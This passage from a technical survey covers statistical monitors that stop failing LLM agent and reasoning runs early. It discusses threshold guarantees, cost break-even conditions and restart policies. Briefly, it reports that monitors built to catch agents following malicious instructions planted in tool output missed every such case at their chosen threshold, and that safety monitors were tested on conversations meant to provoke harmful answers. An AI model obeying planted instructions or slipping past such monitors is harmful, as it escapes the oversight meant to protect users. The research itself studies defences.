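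These savings come from the version with the two-point margin, not from cascades that passed the formal certificate. Average retention stayed within 2.4 points of the target throughout, but an operator deploys a single cascade, which can do worse than the average. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, retention fell below the 90% target in four of the 20 splits with the margin and in eight without it.

The cascade saves few tokens when successes are scarce. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 episodes, and the cascade saved 2% to 4% of tokens.

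### How many successes a promise needs

The certificate has a limit that no probe can overcome. Suppose the frozen cascade runs on n new successful episodes and stops none of them, the best possible result. If its true retention rate is r, the probability of this result is r to the power n. Rates that make the result less likely than 5% can be ruled out at 95% confidence. The lowest rate that remains satisfies

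rⁿ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successes, the limit is 0.974, so the operator can't certify 98% retention even for a cascade that never stops anything. A 99% promise requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 successful episodes. A 98% promise takes 149, a 95% promise 59 and a 90% promise 29. If the cascade stops even one success during certification, the 99% promise needs 473.

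Failed episodes don't count towards these totals. At Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on ALFWorld, collecting 299 successes would take about 1,350 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Eight attempts at the same TextCraft task are likely to resemble one another, so 299 successes spread over 40 tasks are weaker evidence than 299 successes on different tasks. Ruan and colleagues keep all episodes of a task in the same split, which prevents leakage between splits, but the Clopper–Pearson bound still counts each episode as an independent trial.

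Gao instead counts groups of related runs, which makes the shortage of data more visible. In a test of predicting task failure for a browser agent, the calibration data had only 23 independent groups with successful runs, fewer than the 29 needed to limit false alarms to 10%. No threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

### One threshold for the whole trace

A trace passes every check exactly when its highest failure score stays at or below the threshold. The operator can record the highest score of each successful calibration trace and use those scores to set a single threshold. This threshold accounts for the fact that a successful trace may be wrongly flagged at more than one step.

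Conformal methods set this threshold by ranking. Suppose there are 99 successful calibration traces and a new attempt that will also succeed. If the 100 traces are exchangeable, meaning they behave like random draws from one pool, the new trace's maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The operator sets the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration maximum. The new trace exceeds it only if its maximum ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. This 5% probability holds for any score and any number of checks.

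*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in its CRC (conformal risk control) Monitor. At each step, a separate verifier model estimates whether the reasoning is still correct, and the monitor stops the attempt the first time that estimate falls below the threshold.

The 5% limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 traces and continuous scores, about 44% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true false abort rate exceeds 5%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also offer a stricter version, with a more cautious threshold, that keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets. For example, the conformal rule permits four false aborts among the 99 calibration traces, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence permits one.

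Ruan and colleagues compared the two kinds of threshold on a single gate with a 95% retention target. For Llama-3.2-3B, the conformal gate retained 93.3% of successes on average, and the Clopper–Pearson gate retained 97.2%.

For a given limit on false aborts, the number of failures the monitor catches depends on the score it uses. Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitor on mathematics problems that Mistral-7B solved 26% of the time. With false aborts limited to about 30%, it caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions using the verifier's scores, but only about half using Mistral's own token probabilities. Their method can instead limit the share of failures missed, but this causes more false aborts.

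### Evidence that accumulates over steps

The CRC Monitor compares only the latest score with its threshold. E-valuator uses the whole history of scores, and treats monitoring as a statistical test that can stop at any step. Its test statistic is the ratio

M = P(scores so far | failure) / P(scores so far | success)

Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the likelihood ratio M with a small classifier for each step. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed overall, but the classifier gives the current attempt a 20% chance of success based on the attempt's scores so far. The odds of failure are then 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying by the overall odds of success, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, gives M = 6, which means the observed scores are six times as likely in a failing attempt as in a successful one.

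If the ratio were exact, its average over successful attempts would stay at 1, like the expected money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. A threshold of 20 would therefore keep false aborts to at most 5% regardless of the number of checks, and setting it would require no calibration data.

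In practice the ratio is an estimate, and errors in that estimate can break the guarantee. When Schirmer and colleagues tested this version on Mistral's solutions, its false abort rate exceeded limits of 5% and 10%.

Sadhuka and colleagues' main method therefore sets the threshold from the highest value of M in each successful calibration trace, using a binomial bound similar to Clopper–Pearson. If calibration and future successes are independent draws from the same distribution, the false abort rate stays within the limit with high probability over the choice of calibration data. At a 5% limit, their experimental settings require at least 116 successful traces to set the threshold, plus separate data to train the classifiers.

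E-valuator stayed within its false abort limits on all six datasets tested, which covered mathematics and question answering. With a 40% limit on HotpotQA, where questions require several pieces of information, it caught 78% of failures and had a false abort rate of 31%. A simpler rule, which applied the same kind of threshold to the verifier's latest score, caught 36% with a false abort rate of 12%. Part of that gap arises because the simpler rule stayed much further below the 40% limit. On the MATH benchmark, one E-valuator setting used 84% of the original tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, so a guaranteed limit on false aborts doesn't by itself make stopping worthwhile.

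Schirmer and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for the full history. On mathematics, their single-score rule caught about as many failures as E-valuator and caught them earlier. Verifier quality may explain the difference. The verifiers in the E-valuator study had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.70, and combining several weak scores can add information that the latest one lacks. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, E-valuator did best on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The verifier for those was a general safety filter not trained for the task. At a 20% limit, E-valuator caught 54% of the harmful conversations and the CRC Monitor caught 32%, according to the newsletter article *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*.

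### When the task or the model changes

All these guarantees require the calibration data to resemble the attempts the monitor is later used on. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, deliberately broke this condition. They aim to stop models from reasoning at length about unanswerable questions, such as the tank problem without the pump's rate. They count any stop on an answerable question as false, whether or not the model would have got it right. Their limit on false stops therefore doesn't directly cover false aborts, but the thresholds work in the same way.

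They monitor 102 phrases such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". Every 250 tokens, their Maxwise rule computes the density of these phrases, meaning their number per token so far. They set the threshold by applying the conformal ranking to the highest density in each calibration trace, so the guarantee also holds on average and under exchangeability.

The Renewal rule from Xie and colleagues stops the model when the gaps between phrases are much shorter than in calibration traces. Because the rule is applied repeatedly, each check has a stricter limit. With ten checks and an overall limit of 5%, the limit per check is 0.51%. This correction assumes independent checks, and the rule's statistical model assumes independent gaps and long traces. Xie and colleagues set the number of checks from the median length of the calibration traces, so longer traces undergo more checks than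 the correction allows for. They present the rule as an approximation without an exact guarantee.

They set every threshold on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with a 5% limit on false stops, and then tested the rules on four other sets. For comparison, they applied the same type of threshold to trace length and to a hidden-state probe trained to recognize unanswerable questions. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions on which each rule stopped the model. The probe figures are for Qwen3-14B, and the others are averages over 12 models.

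| Rule | Similar problems (GSM-MC) | Simpler arithmetic (UMWP) | Harder problems (MiP) | High school and college (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwise | 5.4 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Renewal | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Trace length | 4.5 | 0.6 | 20.7 | 12.9 |
| Hidden-state probe | 6.0 | 2.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |

The length rule has the same formal guarantee as Maxwise, but a limit suited to short traces cuts off many longer ones on harder problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on held-out GSM8K traces but stopped the model on two-fifths of the answerable questions in the harder sets. Probes on three other models had false stop rates of 31% to 44% on those sets. Xie and colleagues suggest that hidden states mix several signals, and that the probe relied on some that don't carry over to other problems.

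The phrase rules held up much better, even though the conformal guarantee no longer applied and the Renewal rule never had one. The phrases probably stay rare on answerable problems of any difficulty. Both rules stopped the model on roughly half to three-quarters of the unanswerable questions.

A threshold can also fail on new tasks from the same benchmark. Gao tested hidden-state monitors that predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, using the same agent for calibration and testing. Thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of about 0.2%. Another monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at its threshold for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in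 which the agent followed the instructions.

Changing the model requires a new probe, and possibly a different layer, because a probe depends on how one particular model represents information. Ruan and colleagues advise refitting the probes, the thresholds and the check on overall retention with newly labelled data after any such change. E-valuator and the CRC Monitor can keep the same verifier, but they need new calibration traces because a new model changes the scores that successful attempts receive. Xie and colleagues' phrases came from four models and worked on 12, but each model still needed its own threshold.

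Because stopped attempts have no final label, an operator may not notice when a threshold stops working. Letting a random sample of flagged attempts finish would supply some of the missing labels, but it would use more tokens.

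## When stopping early saves more than it costs

A monitor can keep false aborts below a guaranteed limit and still cost more than it saves. Its checks use computation, stopping a run that would have succeeded leaves a task unsolved, and stopping a failing run late saves little. Liang and colleagues, who developed the StopLoss monitor for coding agents, combine these effects in the cost per retained solve, which is the total bill for all runs, including the monitor's checks, divided by the number of runs that still end in a solved task.

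### The break-even condition

Suppose a set of runs costs C in total if nobody interrupts them, and S of them succeed. The cost per solve is C/S. Now add a monitor. Let g be the share of C that its stops avoid, m the cost of its checks as a share of C, and r the share of the S successes that it stops. The bill becomes C(1 − g + m), and S(1 − r) solves remain, so

new cost per solve ÷ old cost per solve = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

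The monitor pays for itself when this ratio is below 1, which means

g > m + r

Ranking quality does not appear in the condition, and a monitor that ranks runs well can fail it. Liang and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. At each check, a general-purpose model acting as judge read the agent's recent steps and estimated the probability of failure. Claude Opus 5 was the best judge in the study, with an AUROC of 0.747 among runs that had spent similar amounts. Its stops avoided 16.0% of the execution cost and lost 4.3% of the successes, but its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs themselves:

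(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) = 1.347

Each solved task cost 34.7% more with the monitor than without it. If the checks had been free, the same stops would have lowered the cost per solved task by 12%.

The condition also prices a lost success at exactly the average cost of a solve. This suits an operator with a fixed budget and a long queue of similar tasks, because the money saved on one task pays for solves on others. An operator who needs these particular tasks solved loses more. Yang and colleagues value a run at λQ − cost, where Q is 1 if the run solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is what a solved task is worth. On that measure, stopping pays when

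g − m > r × λ / (C/S)

The two conditions are equivalent only when a solved task is worth no more than the average cost of getting one. Few people would run an agent in that case, so g > m + r is best read as a minimum requirement.

### A small monitor trained on outcomes

StopLoss is designed to meet the condition by making m very small. Liang and colleagues took recorded runs on 4,867 programming tasks and cut them into 61,315 windows, each covering the few recent steps that the monitor reads at one check. They labeled every window from a failed run ABORT and every window from a successful run CONTINUE, except at the last two steps of a successful run, which they labeled DELIVER. Even sensible early work in a failed run is therefore labeled ABORT, as it is for probes trained on final labels.

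They then fine-tuned small open models to predict the label. At each check, the monitor processes the window once, without generating text, and compares the probabilities of the three labels. The failure score is ABORT's share of their total probability. The main version averages the scores of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained with different random seeds. One check costs about $0.00024 in GPU time, and the six general-purpose judges cost 9 to 225 times as much.

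Liang and colleagues set the threshold for GPT agents using 90 successful runs from a separate benchmark. They took the highest score in each run and chose a threshold that would stop at most 5% of the runs. They set a second threshold for Claude agents in the same way.

The resulting scores are only moderately informative. Among runs that had spent similar amounts, their AUROC was 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 for the same model before training and 0.47 to 0.53 for a score that only counts steps. The table shows how useful the scores were on Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more. The last column gives the range across the three judges tested in each setting.

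| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solve, StopLoss | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solve, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% | +8.4% to +116.8% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% | +10.3% to +34.7% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% to +59.3% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% | −29.0% to −17.2% |

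In the first setting, the 425 runs cost $28.44 and StopLoss's checks cost $0.44. The most expensive GPT judge's checks cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. But StopLoss's 4.5% saving comes from very few stops. It stopped six of the 119 failures and three of the 306 successes, and in a slightly larger set of runs, three of its eight correct stops accounted for two-thirds of the execution cost they avoided. The estimated cost of the checks also leaves out training, idle hardware and serving overhead, and the saving would disappear if the checks cost 3.8 times the estimate. In the second setting, StopLoss never stopped a run, so it only added its own cost.

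The savings on Pro are larger and would remain even if the checks were ten times as expensive. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, stopping early lost 40 of the 144 successes, or 28%. The published figures imply that the stops avoided about 46% of the execution cost and the checks added about 1%, so the condition holds comfortably, because 46 is more than 1 + 28. However, if a solved task is worth more than about 1.6 times the average cost per solved task, the operator would do better to let every run finish. On Verified that threshold is about 5.5 times, although it depends on just three lost successes.

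The base model also matters. On Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version built on Qwen3-8B lowered the cost per solve by 48.1% but kept only 83.2% of the successes.

A monitor that reads only the last few steps may detect visible trouble more readily than a wrong solution that looks finished. In one run that eventually succeeded, the agent was struggling with an unresponsive terminal at step 20, and StopLoss gave it a failure score of 0.955. In another run that failed, the agent reported that its local tests passed and that it was ready to finish, and the score never rose above 0.550.

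### One threshold, two false abort rates

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, StopLoss ranked runs about equally well on both benchmarks (0.622 on Verified, 0.614 on Pro). But at the same threshold, it stopped 1.0% of successful runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro, against a target of 5%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that run length is one likely cause. Successful runs had a median of 13 tool steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, and a longer run has more chances to cross the threshold. But this difference in length can explain only a small part of the gap. With checks at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, a 13-step run is checked three times and a 16-step run four times. If three independent checks produce a false abort rate of 1.0%, four would produce about 1.3%, and even six would produce only about 2%.

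Most of the increase must then come from successful runs scoring higher on Pro, the other cause Liang and colleagues mention. AUROC cannot show such a shift because it depends only on how runs rank within each benchmark. An operator therefore needs successful runs from their own tasks to set a threshold, even when the ranking carries over to those tasks.

### What a replay can measure

These results come from replays of recorded runs and include the overhead of each monitor's checks up to the point where it would have stopped the agent. Yang and colleagues point out that such a replay needs a monitor whose only action is to stop the run, and a record that preserves everything the monitor would have read.

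A replay is much more precise than a live trial because it compares the same runs with and without the stopping rule. For one of their rules, Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change in the success rate takes 56 tasks in a replay but 1,184 with separate runs, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

In the StopLoss data, each agent attempted each task once, so an AUROC near 0.6 could come entirely from recognizing hard tasks, and replaying the runs can't rule this out. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, with repeated attempts at many of the tasks. On its main dataset, a classifier that used the issue and the first 20,000 tokens of the run had an AUROC of 0.61 over all runs, but it was at chance when comparing attempts at the same task. A fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion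 parameters, a smaller relative of the StopLoss monitors, was also at chance on that comparison.

Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a monitor of this kind acts as a delayed filter for hard tasks, and that an operator should apply the filter before the agent starts. Their own results weaken this argument a little, since predictions from the issue description alone reached only 0.57. If StopLoss works the same way, its savings are still real, but screening tasks in advance might achieve a good part of them without running the first five steps.

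### Asking the agent for a forecast

An agent's own model tends to be too hopeful when it forecasts whether a run will succeed, even though it has already processed the whole run. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that all the models they tested were overconfident, though most ranked tasks better than chance. The models chose which tasks to take on roughly rationally given their estimates, so their poor decisions came from the estimates. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini reviewed completed work and predicted success for 77% of it, but the actual rate was 22%.

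*BAGEN* tests forecasts made partway through a run. Five frontier models first worked without a budget limit on four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), multi-step web-style searches (Search-R1), software issues (SWE-bench) and the management of a simulated warehouse business. It then replayed each run and, after every turn but the last, asked the same model how much more budget it needed. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

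The warehouse tasks account for a large part of that result. They have no natural pass or fail, so *BAGEN* assigned each run a cash target and resource limits, and made half of these combinations impossible to meet. The models saved 42% to 91% of the tokens in failed warehouse runs, compared with 7% to 51% on software issues and 0% to 19% on searches, which are short. The warehouse tasks also produced 545 of the 562 false "impossible" answers. *BAGEN*'s false abort rates of 2.2% to 6.6% count these answers per prefix, so a run with a dozen prefixes could be wrongly judged impossible at any of them.

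The warnings also came late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their ratings changed sharply only in the last fifth.

More importantly, *BAGEN* leaves out the cost of the forecasts, which amounts to setting m to zero. Each forecast requires a frontier model to process the run so far. The Claude Opus 5 judge cost almost half as much as the runs, even though it read only a few recent steps and usually skipped two steps between checks. It is therefore unclear whether the savings in *BAGEN* would cover the cost of the forecasts.

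Training can correct much of the overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent on simulated household tasks for stating a confidence that matched the final outcome. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was less accurate at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, which the monitors in the coding data also failed to do.

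### Agents that see no progress and carry on

A correct judgment saves nothing unless the agent acts on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions that required two facts from a small collection of articles, with a limit of eight actions. In some runs, they made the search tool return paragraphs belonging to other questions. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful. The original agent never saw this added question, so the question could not influence the run.

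Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded rated 97% to 100% of the broken tool's results useless. But after five such ratings in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they nearly always searched until they reached the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated five results in a row useless on 284 questions, and answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the researchers made it answer from memory after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 right.

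Coding agents also often keep working after their code is correct. When an agent's own tests first passed, Yang and colleagues asked it whether to submit the code. It answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the code already passed the hidden tests.

Giving the search agents more information did not reliably make them stop early. When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models about the eight-action limit, the models gave most of their answers on the broken tool at the eighth action. With a limit of sixteen, they typically answered at the sixteenth. Adding the rule "stop after five useless results" to the prompt helped only partly, if at all, and showing the smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them stop based on that count.

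Taking the decision away from the agent worked. After five consecutive judgments of "useless", the surrounding program disabled the search tool, so the model could only answer. Averaged over five patterns of tool failure and one condition without failure, this raised the success rate by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for five of the models. The overall gain was too small to be statistically clear for Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that already stopped partly on the evidence.

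The rule requires a judgment after every result, which brings back the overhead of monitoring. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The net score is the share of correct answers minus 0.05 times the number of calls per question, counting both searches and extra calls to the model.

| Condition | Correct answers | Searches per question | Extra calls per question | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
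| No rule | 44.8% | 4.79 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Agent told the limit | 46.4% | 3.85 | 0 | 0.272 |
| Rule, asking for judgments | 47.4% | 4.09 | 4.01 | 0.069 |
| Rule, reading judgments from the trace | 48.4% | 4.07 | 0.31 | 0.265 |
| Told the limit, and rule reading from the trace | 47.8% | 3.50 | 0.18 | 0.294 |

Asking for judgments doubled the number of calls and eliminated the gain from stopping early. Counting a one-word judgment as equal to a search is severe, but the stopping rule would beat having no rule only if a judgment counted as less than about 30% of a search. Using a simple keyword program to extract judgments from the agent's reasoning avoided nearly all of this overhead. This method works only if the agent writes its judgments down, which Qwen2.5-7B rarely did.

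The limit of five also fits the experiment, where a broken tool either recovered within three results or never did. When Zhang and colleagues had the tool recover after five failures instead, the rule stopped the agent just before the search would have worked. The rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate in that test by 21 percentage points.

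## Why a forecast of failure does not settle what to do next

A rule for stopping a failing attempt weighs the cost of finishing it against the chance that it succeeds. When the operator can also retry or repair, the same forecast can call for different actions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A monitor trained on final labels estimates the chance that the current attempt succeeds if it continues.
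2. The best action also depends on the chance of success from a fresh start, the chance from an earlier step, and the cost of each.
3. Attempts with the same forecast can differ in those chances and costs.
4. The operator therefore cannot choose the action from the forecast alone.

### Two attempts with the same forecast

The continuation value V(t) is the chance of success if the model continues from the current prefix. V(0) is the chance if it retries from the bare problem, and V(s) is the chance if it goes back to an earlier step s to repair an error. A failure score estimates only 1 − V(t), but the operator needs all three values to compare the options.

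In an invented example, a monitor gives a failure score of 0.90 to two attempts, one at a geometry problem and one at a number theory problem. The score is exactly right for both, and each attempt needs another 10,000 tokens to finish. A retry takes 12,000 tokens on either problem, but it succeeds 60% of the time in geometry and 2% in number theory. The geometry attempt also contains a sound earlier step, and regenerating from there takes 4,000 tokens and succeeds 70% of the time. The number theory attempt has no such step.

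| Action | Tokens | Geometry: chance of success | Geometry: correct answers per million tokens | Number theory: chance of success | Number theory: correct answers per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Retry | 12,000 | 60% | 50 | 2% | 1.7 |
| Repair | 4,000 | 70% | 175 | none available | none available |
| Give up | 0 | 0% | none | 0% | none |

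In geometry, retrying yields five times as many correct answers per token as continuing, and repairing yields more than three times as many as retrying. In number theory, continuing yields six times as many correct answers per token as retrying, even though the attempt will probably fail.

Giving up may still be the best choice on the number theory problems. Continuing takes an average of 100,000 tokens per correct answer, so the operator should drop the problem if the answer isn't worth that many tokens, or if other problems take fewer tokens per correct answer.

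Moving the threshold would not help, because the right threshold differs between geometry and number theory. Continuing beats a retry only when V(t) is above 50% in geometry and above about 1.7% in number theory.

Correct answers per token and tokens per solve are suitable measures for an operator who shares one budget across many problems. An operator with a single problem and a fixed number of tokens left should instead compare each option's chance of success within that limit. If only 10,000 tokens remain, a retry that needs 12,000 will not finish.

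### What training on final labels estimates

The first premise holds for probes because training on final labels pushes the score towards the average outcome, as in the tank example. Subhnil and colleagues prove this for any training loss that is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Log loss has this property. If a fraction v of the traces with the same hidden states succeed, the average loss for predicting g is

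−v ln g − (1 − v) ln(1 − g)

and this is smallest at g = v. The best possible probe therefore outputs

g*(h) = E[Y | h] = E[V(t) | h]

where h stands for the hidden states up to step t, and Y is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This output can still differ from V(t). If two equally common prefixes produce identical hidden states but have continuation values of 0.05 and 0.15, the best output for both is 0.10.

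The proposition describes an ideal probe with unlimited data, and a real probe will perform worse. But even the ideal probe's current score estimates only V(t), so fitting a real probe better would not provide the other two values.

The operator could try to estimate V(0) by running the same probe on the bare problem, and V(s) by running it at an earlier step. This would replace one forecast with several, and each would have to be accurate for the individual problem. StopLoss can't currently do this because it scores only an agent's recent steps, never the bare problem.

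StopLoss's training labels also record only what happened when the run continued. Liang and colleagues warn that these labels do not prove that a run was beyond recovery "under a different continuation". In the failed tank attempt, even the prefix ending at step 2 would be labeled ABORT, although some rollouts from it succeeded.

### What an alarm is worth

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate how the benefit of a failure alarm depends on the attempt that replaces the stopped one. Imagine 100 attempts, of which 50 would succeed if left alone. A monitor with 90% accuracy flags 45 of the 50 failures and 5 of the 50 successes, and the operator restarts all 50 flagged attempts. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, the restarts gain 45p successes and lose 5(1 − p), for a net change of

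45p − 5(1 − p) = 50p − 5

If p, the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds, is 0, restarting the 50 flagged attempts loses the five that would have succeeded. When p is 0.1, restarting makes no difference on average, and when p is 0.8, it adds 35 successes. The monitor is equally accurate in all three cases. In general, restarting flagged attempts raises the success rate only if p exceeds the share of them that would have succeeded anyway, here 5 in 50. The calculation assumes that running the monitor takes no compute and that the fresh attempt's outcome is independent of the old one's.

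Jain and Vedam also derive an upper limit on what a better forecast could add. A perfect monitor would restart only the attempts that were going to fail. Compared with the better of two fixed policies, always continuing and always restarting, it would raise the success rate by the smaller of

(1 − V(t)) × p and V(t) × (1 − p)

For attempts like the geometry one, always retrying succeeds 60% of the time, and perfect foresight about how the current attempt will end raises that to 64%. For attempts like the number theory one, always continuing succeeds 10% of the time, and perfect foresight raises that to 11.8%. Leaving token use aside, most of the benefit comes from knowing which kind of problem it is, and foresight adds very little.

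Whether it is better to always continue or always restart also depends on the model. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared continuing with restarting at seven checkpoints on mathematics problems, and counted the solved trials lost by making the worse choice for the next block of tokens. Muse Spark 1.2 lost an average of 9.74 solved trials by always continuing and 0.57 by always restarting. Claude Opus 4.8 lost fewer by always continuing (2.24) than by always restarting (3.14).

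The chance of success from a fresh start can depend heavily on how many tokens are left. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), Ministral-3 solved 0% of problems from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, excluding problems it solved instantly. Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12% over the same range. A late restart would therefore have been much less likely to succeed than an early one for Ministral-3, but about as likely for Gemma-4.

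### When the only alternative is to stop

Someone could object that many monitors never restart a run, and that if stopping is the only alternative to continuing, a forecast of failure is all the operator needs. StopLoss, for example, either stops a run or lets it continue, and its break-even condition, g > m + r, does not include the chance of success from a fresh start.

This is nearly right. The operator should continue when

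V(t) / tokens needed to finish > a

where a is the number of correct answers per token that the freed computation would produce elsewhere. A calibrated forecast settles the matter if the operator also knows the cost of finishing and a is the same for every attempt. An operator with a long queue of unrelated tasks is roughly in this position. The caveat about StopLoss's labels is then harmless, because the decision depends only on what happens if the run continues.

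The number of tokens needed to finish an attempt can change whether to stop it, even when the forecast stays the same. Suppose two attempts each have a 10% chance of success, but one needs 1,000 more tokens and the other needs 50,000. Finishing attempts like the first yields 100 correct answers per million tokens on average, while finishing attempts like the second yields 2. If the rest of the queue yields 10 per million tokens, the operator should finish the first attempt and stop the second.

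The objection fails when the operator spends the freed tokens on the same problem, because a then depends on the problem. In the example, a is 50 per million tokens for a geometry retry and 1.7 for a number theory retry. Even a forecast of certain failure rules out only continuing, so the operator still has to choose between retrying, repairing and giving up.

### When restarting beats continuing

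Computer scientists studied this choice long before reasoning models existed, in randomized search programs, which solve puzzles and planning problems by making choices and backtracking at dead ends. Running times vary enormously, because a bad early choice can trap the program in a region with no solution. A restart policy ends each run after a cutoff of T steps and begins again with new random choices.

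Let q(t) be the chance that a run finds a solution within t steps. If the runs are independent, the expected number of steps to a solution is

E(T) = [T − (q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T − 1))] / q(T)

The numerator is the average length of a run, and q(T) is the chance that the run succeeds. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the operator knows q and can observe only how long a run has lasted, the best policy is the fixed cutoff that minimizes E(T). For an operator who knows nothing about q, they gave a universal schedule of cutoffs in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Its expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best fixed cutoff's.

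*Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) uses a small example to show why it matters whether runs are independent. Suppose half of all runs take 10 steps and half take 100. If the length of each run depends only on chance, a cutoff of 10 steps gives an expected time of 10/0.5 = 20 steps, compared with 55 without a cutoff. If the length depends on the problem, so that every run takes 10 steps on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one, runs with a cutoff below 100 will never solve a hard problem, and the best fixed policy is to have no cutoff.

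Suppose a run has reached step 10 without a solution, and the forecast in both situations is that it will succeed after exactly 90 more steps. If the length of a run depends on luck, starting again takes 20 steps on average, so the operator should restart. If it depends on the problem, starting again takes 100 steps, so the operator should continue.

Kautz and colleagues derive a general condition for restarting runs that a predictor has classed as unlucky. The operator should restart such a run if, for every possible extension of it,

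expected extra steps / added chance of a solution > expected steps to a solution with restarts

This is the same comparison as in the token example, where continuing uses 100,000 tokens per correct answer, while retrying uses 20,000 in geometry and 600,000 in number theory. The condition has to cover every extension because a short one may be useless even when a longer one is worthwhile. In the 10-or-100 example, 50 more steps achieve nothing, but 90 guarantee a solution.

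Their experiments also show how much the decision rule matters when the predictions stay the same. Decision trees predicted from each run's first 10 choices whether it would be long or short. On one set of puzzles about completing partly filled grids, restarting every run predicted to be long took an average of 5,220 steps to reach a solution. The best fixed cutoff, which ignored the predictions, took 6,534. A third policy applied one cutoff to runs predicted to be long and another to those predicted to be short, each chosen as the best for that group alone. It took 17,617 steps because it let unlucky runs continue too long. The gap between the two policies that used the predictions was much smaller on the other three problem sets, and only about 1% on one of them.

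The best policy, which sorted runs into more than two groups, took 20% to 50% fewer steps than the best fixed cutoff, according to the paper's results table, though its text gives the improvement as 40% to 65%. Each run was on a different problem, so a single figure for the number of steps a restart would require could be used for all runs.

### Restarting on the same problem

When an operator retries a failed problem, the runs are not independent, because each failure is further evidence that the problem is hard. In *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies*, Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz group training problems by difficulty. After each failed run, they update the probability that the current problem belongs to each group, then choose the next cutoff with a method from their earlier paper, *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs* (2002).

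On all four problem sets, the best single cutoff was too short to solve some test problems, however many times the program restarted. A policy that used a predictor and two difficulty groups solved them in 57% to 72% less time than the universal schedule.

The same updating applies to the token example. Suppose the operator thinks a failing attempt is equally likely to be of the geometry kind or the number theory kind. The forecast for the original attempt stays at 10% throughout, but the chance that a retry succeeds falls from 31% to 19% after one failed retry and to 10% after two. A retry has to succeed at least 12% of the time to yield as many correct answers per token as continuing. The operator should therefore retry twice and then resume the original attempt, if it is still available.

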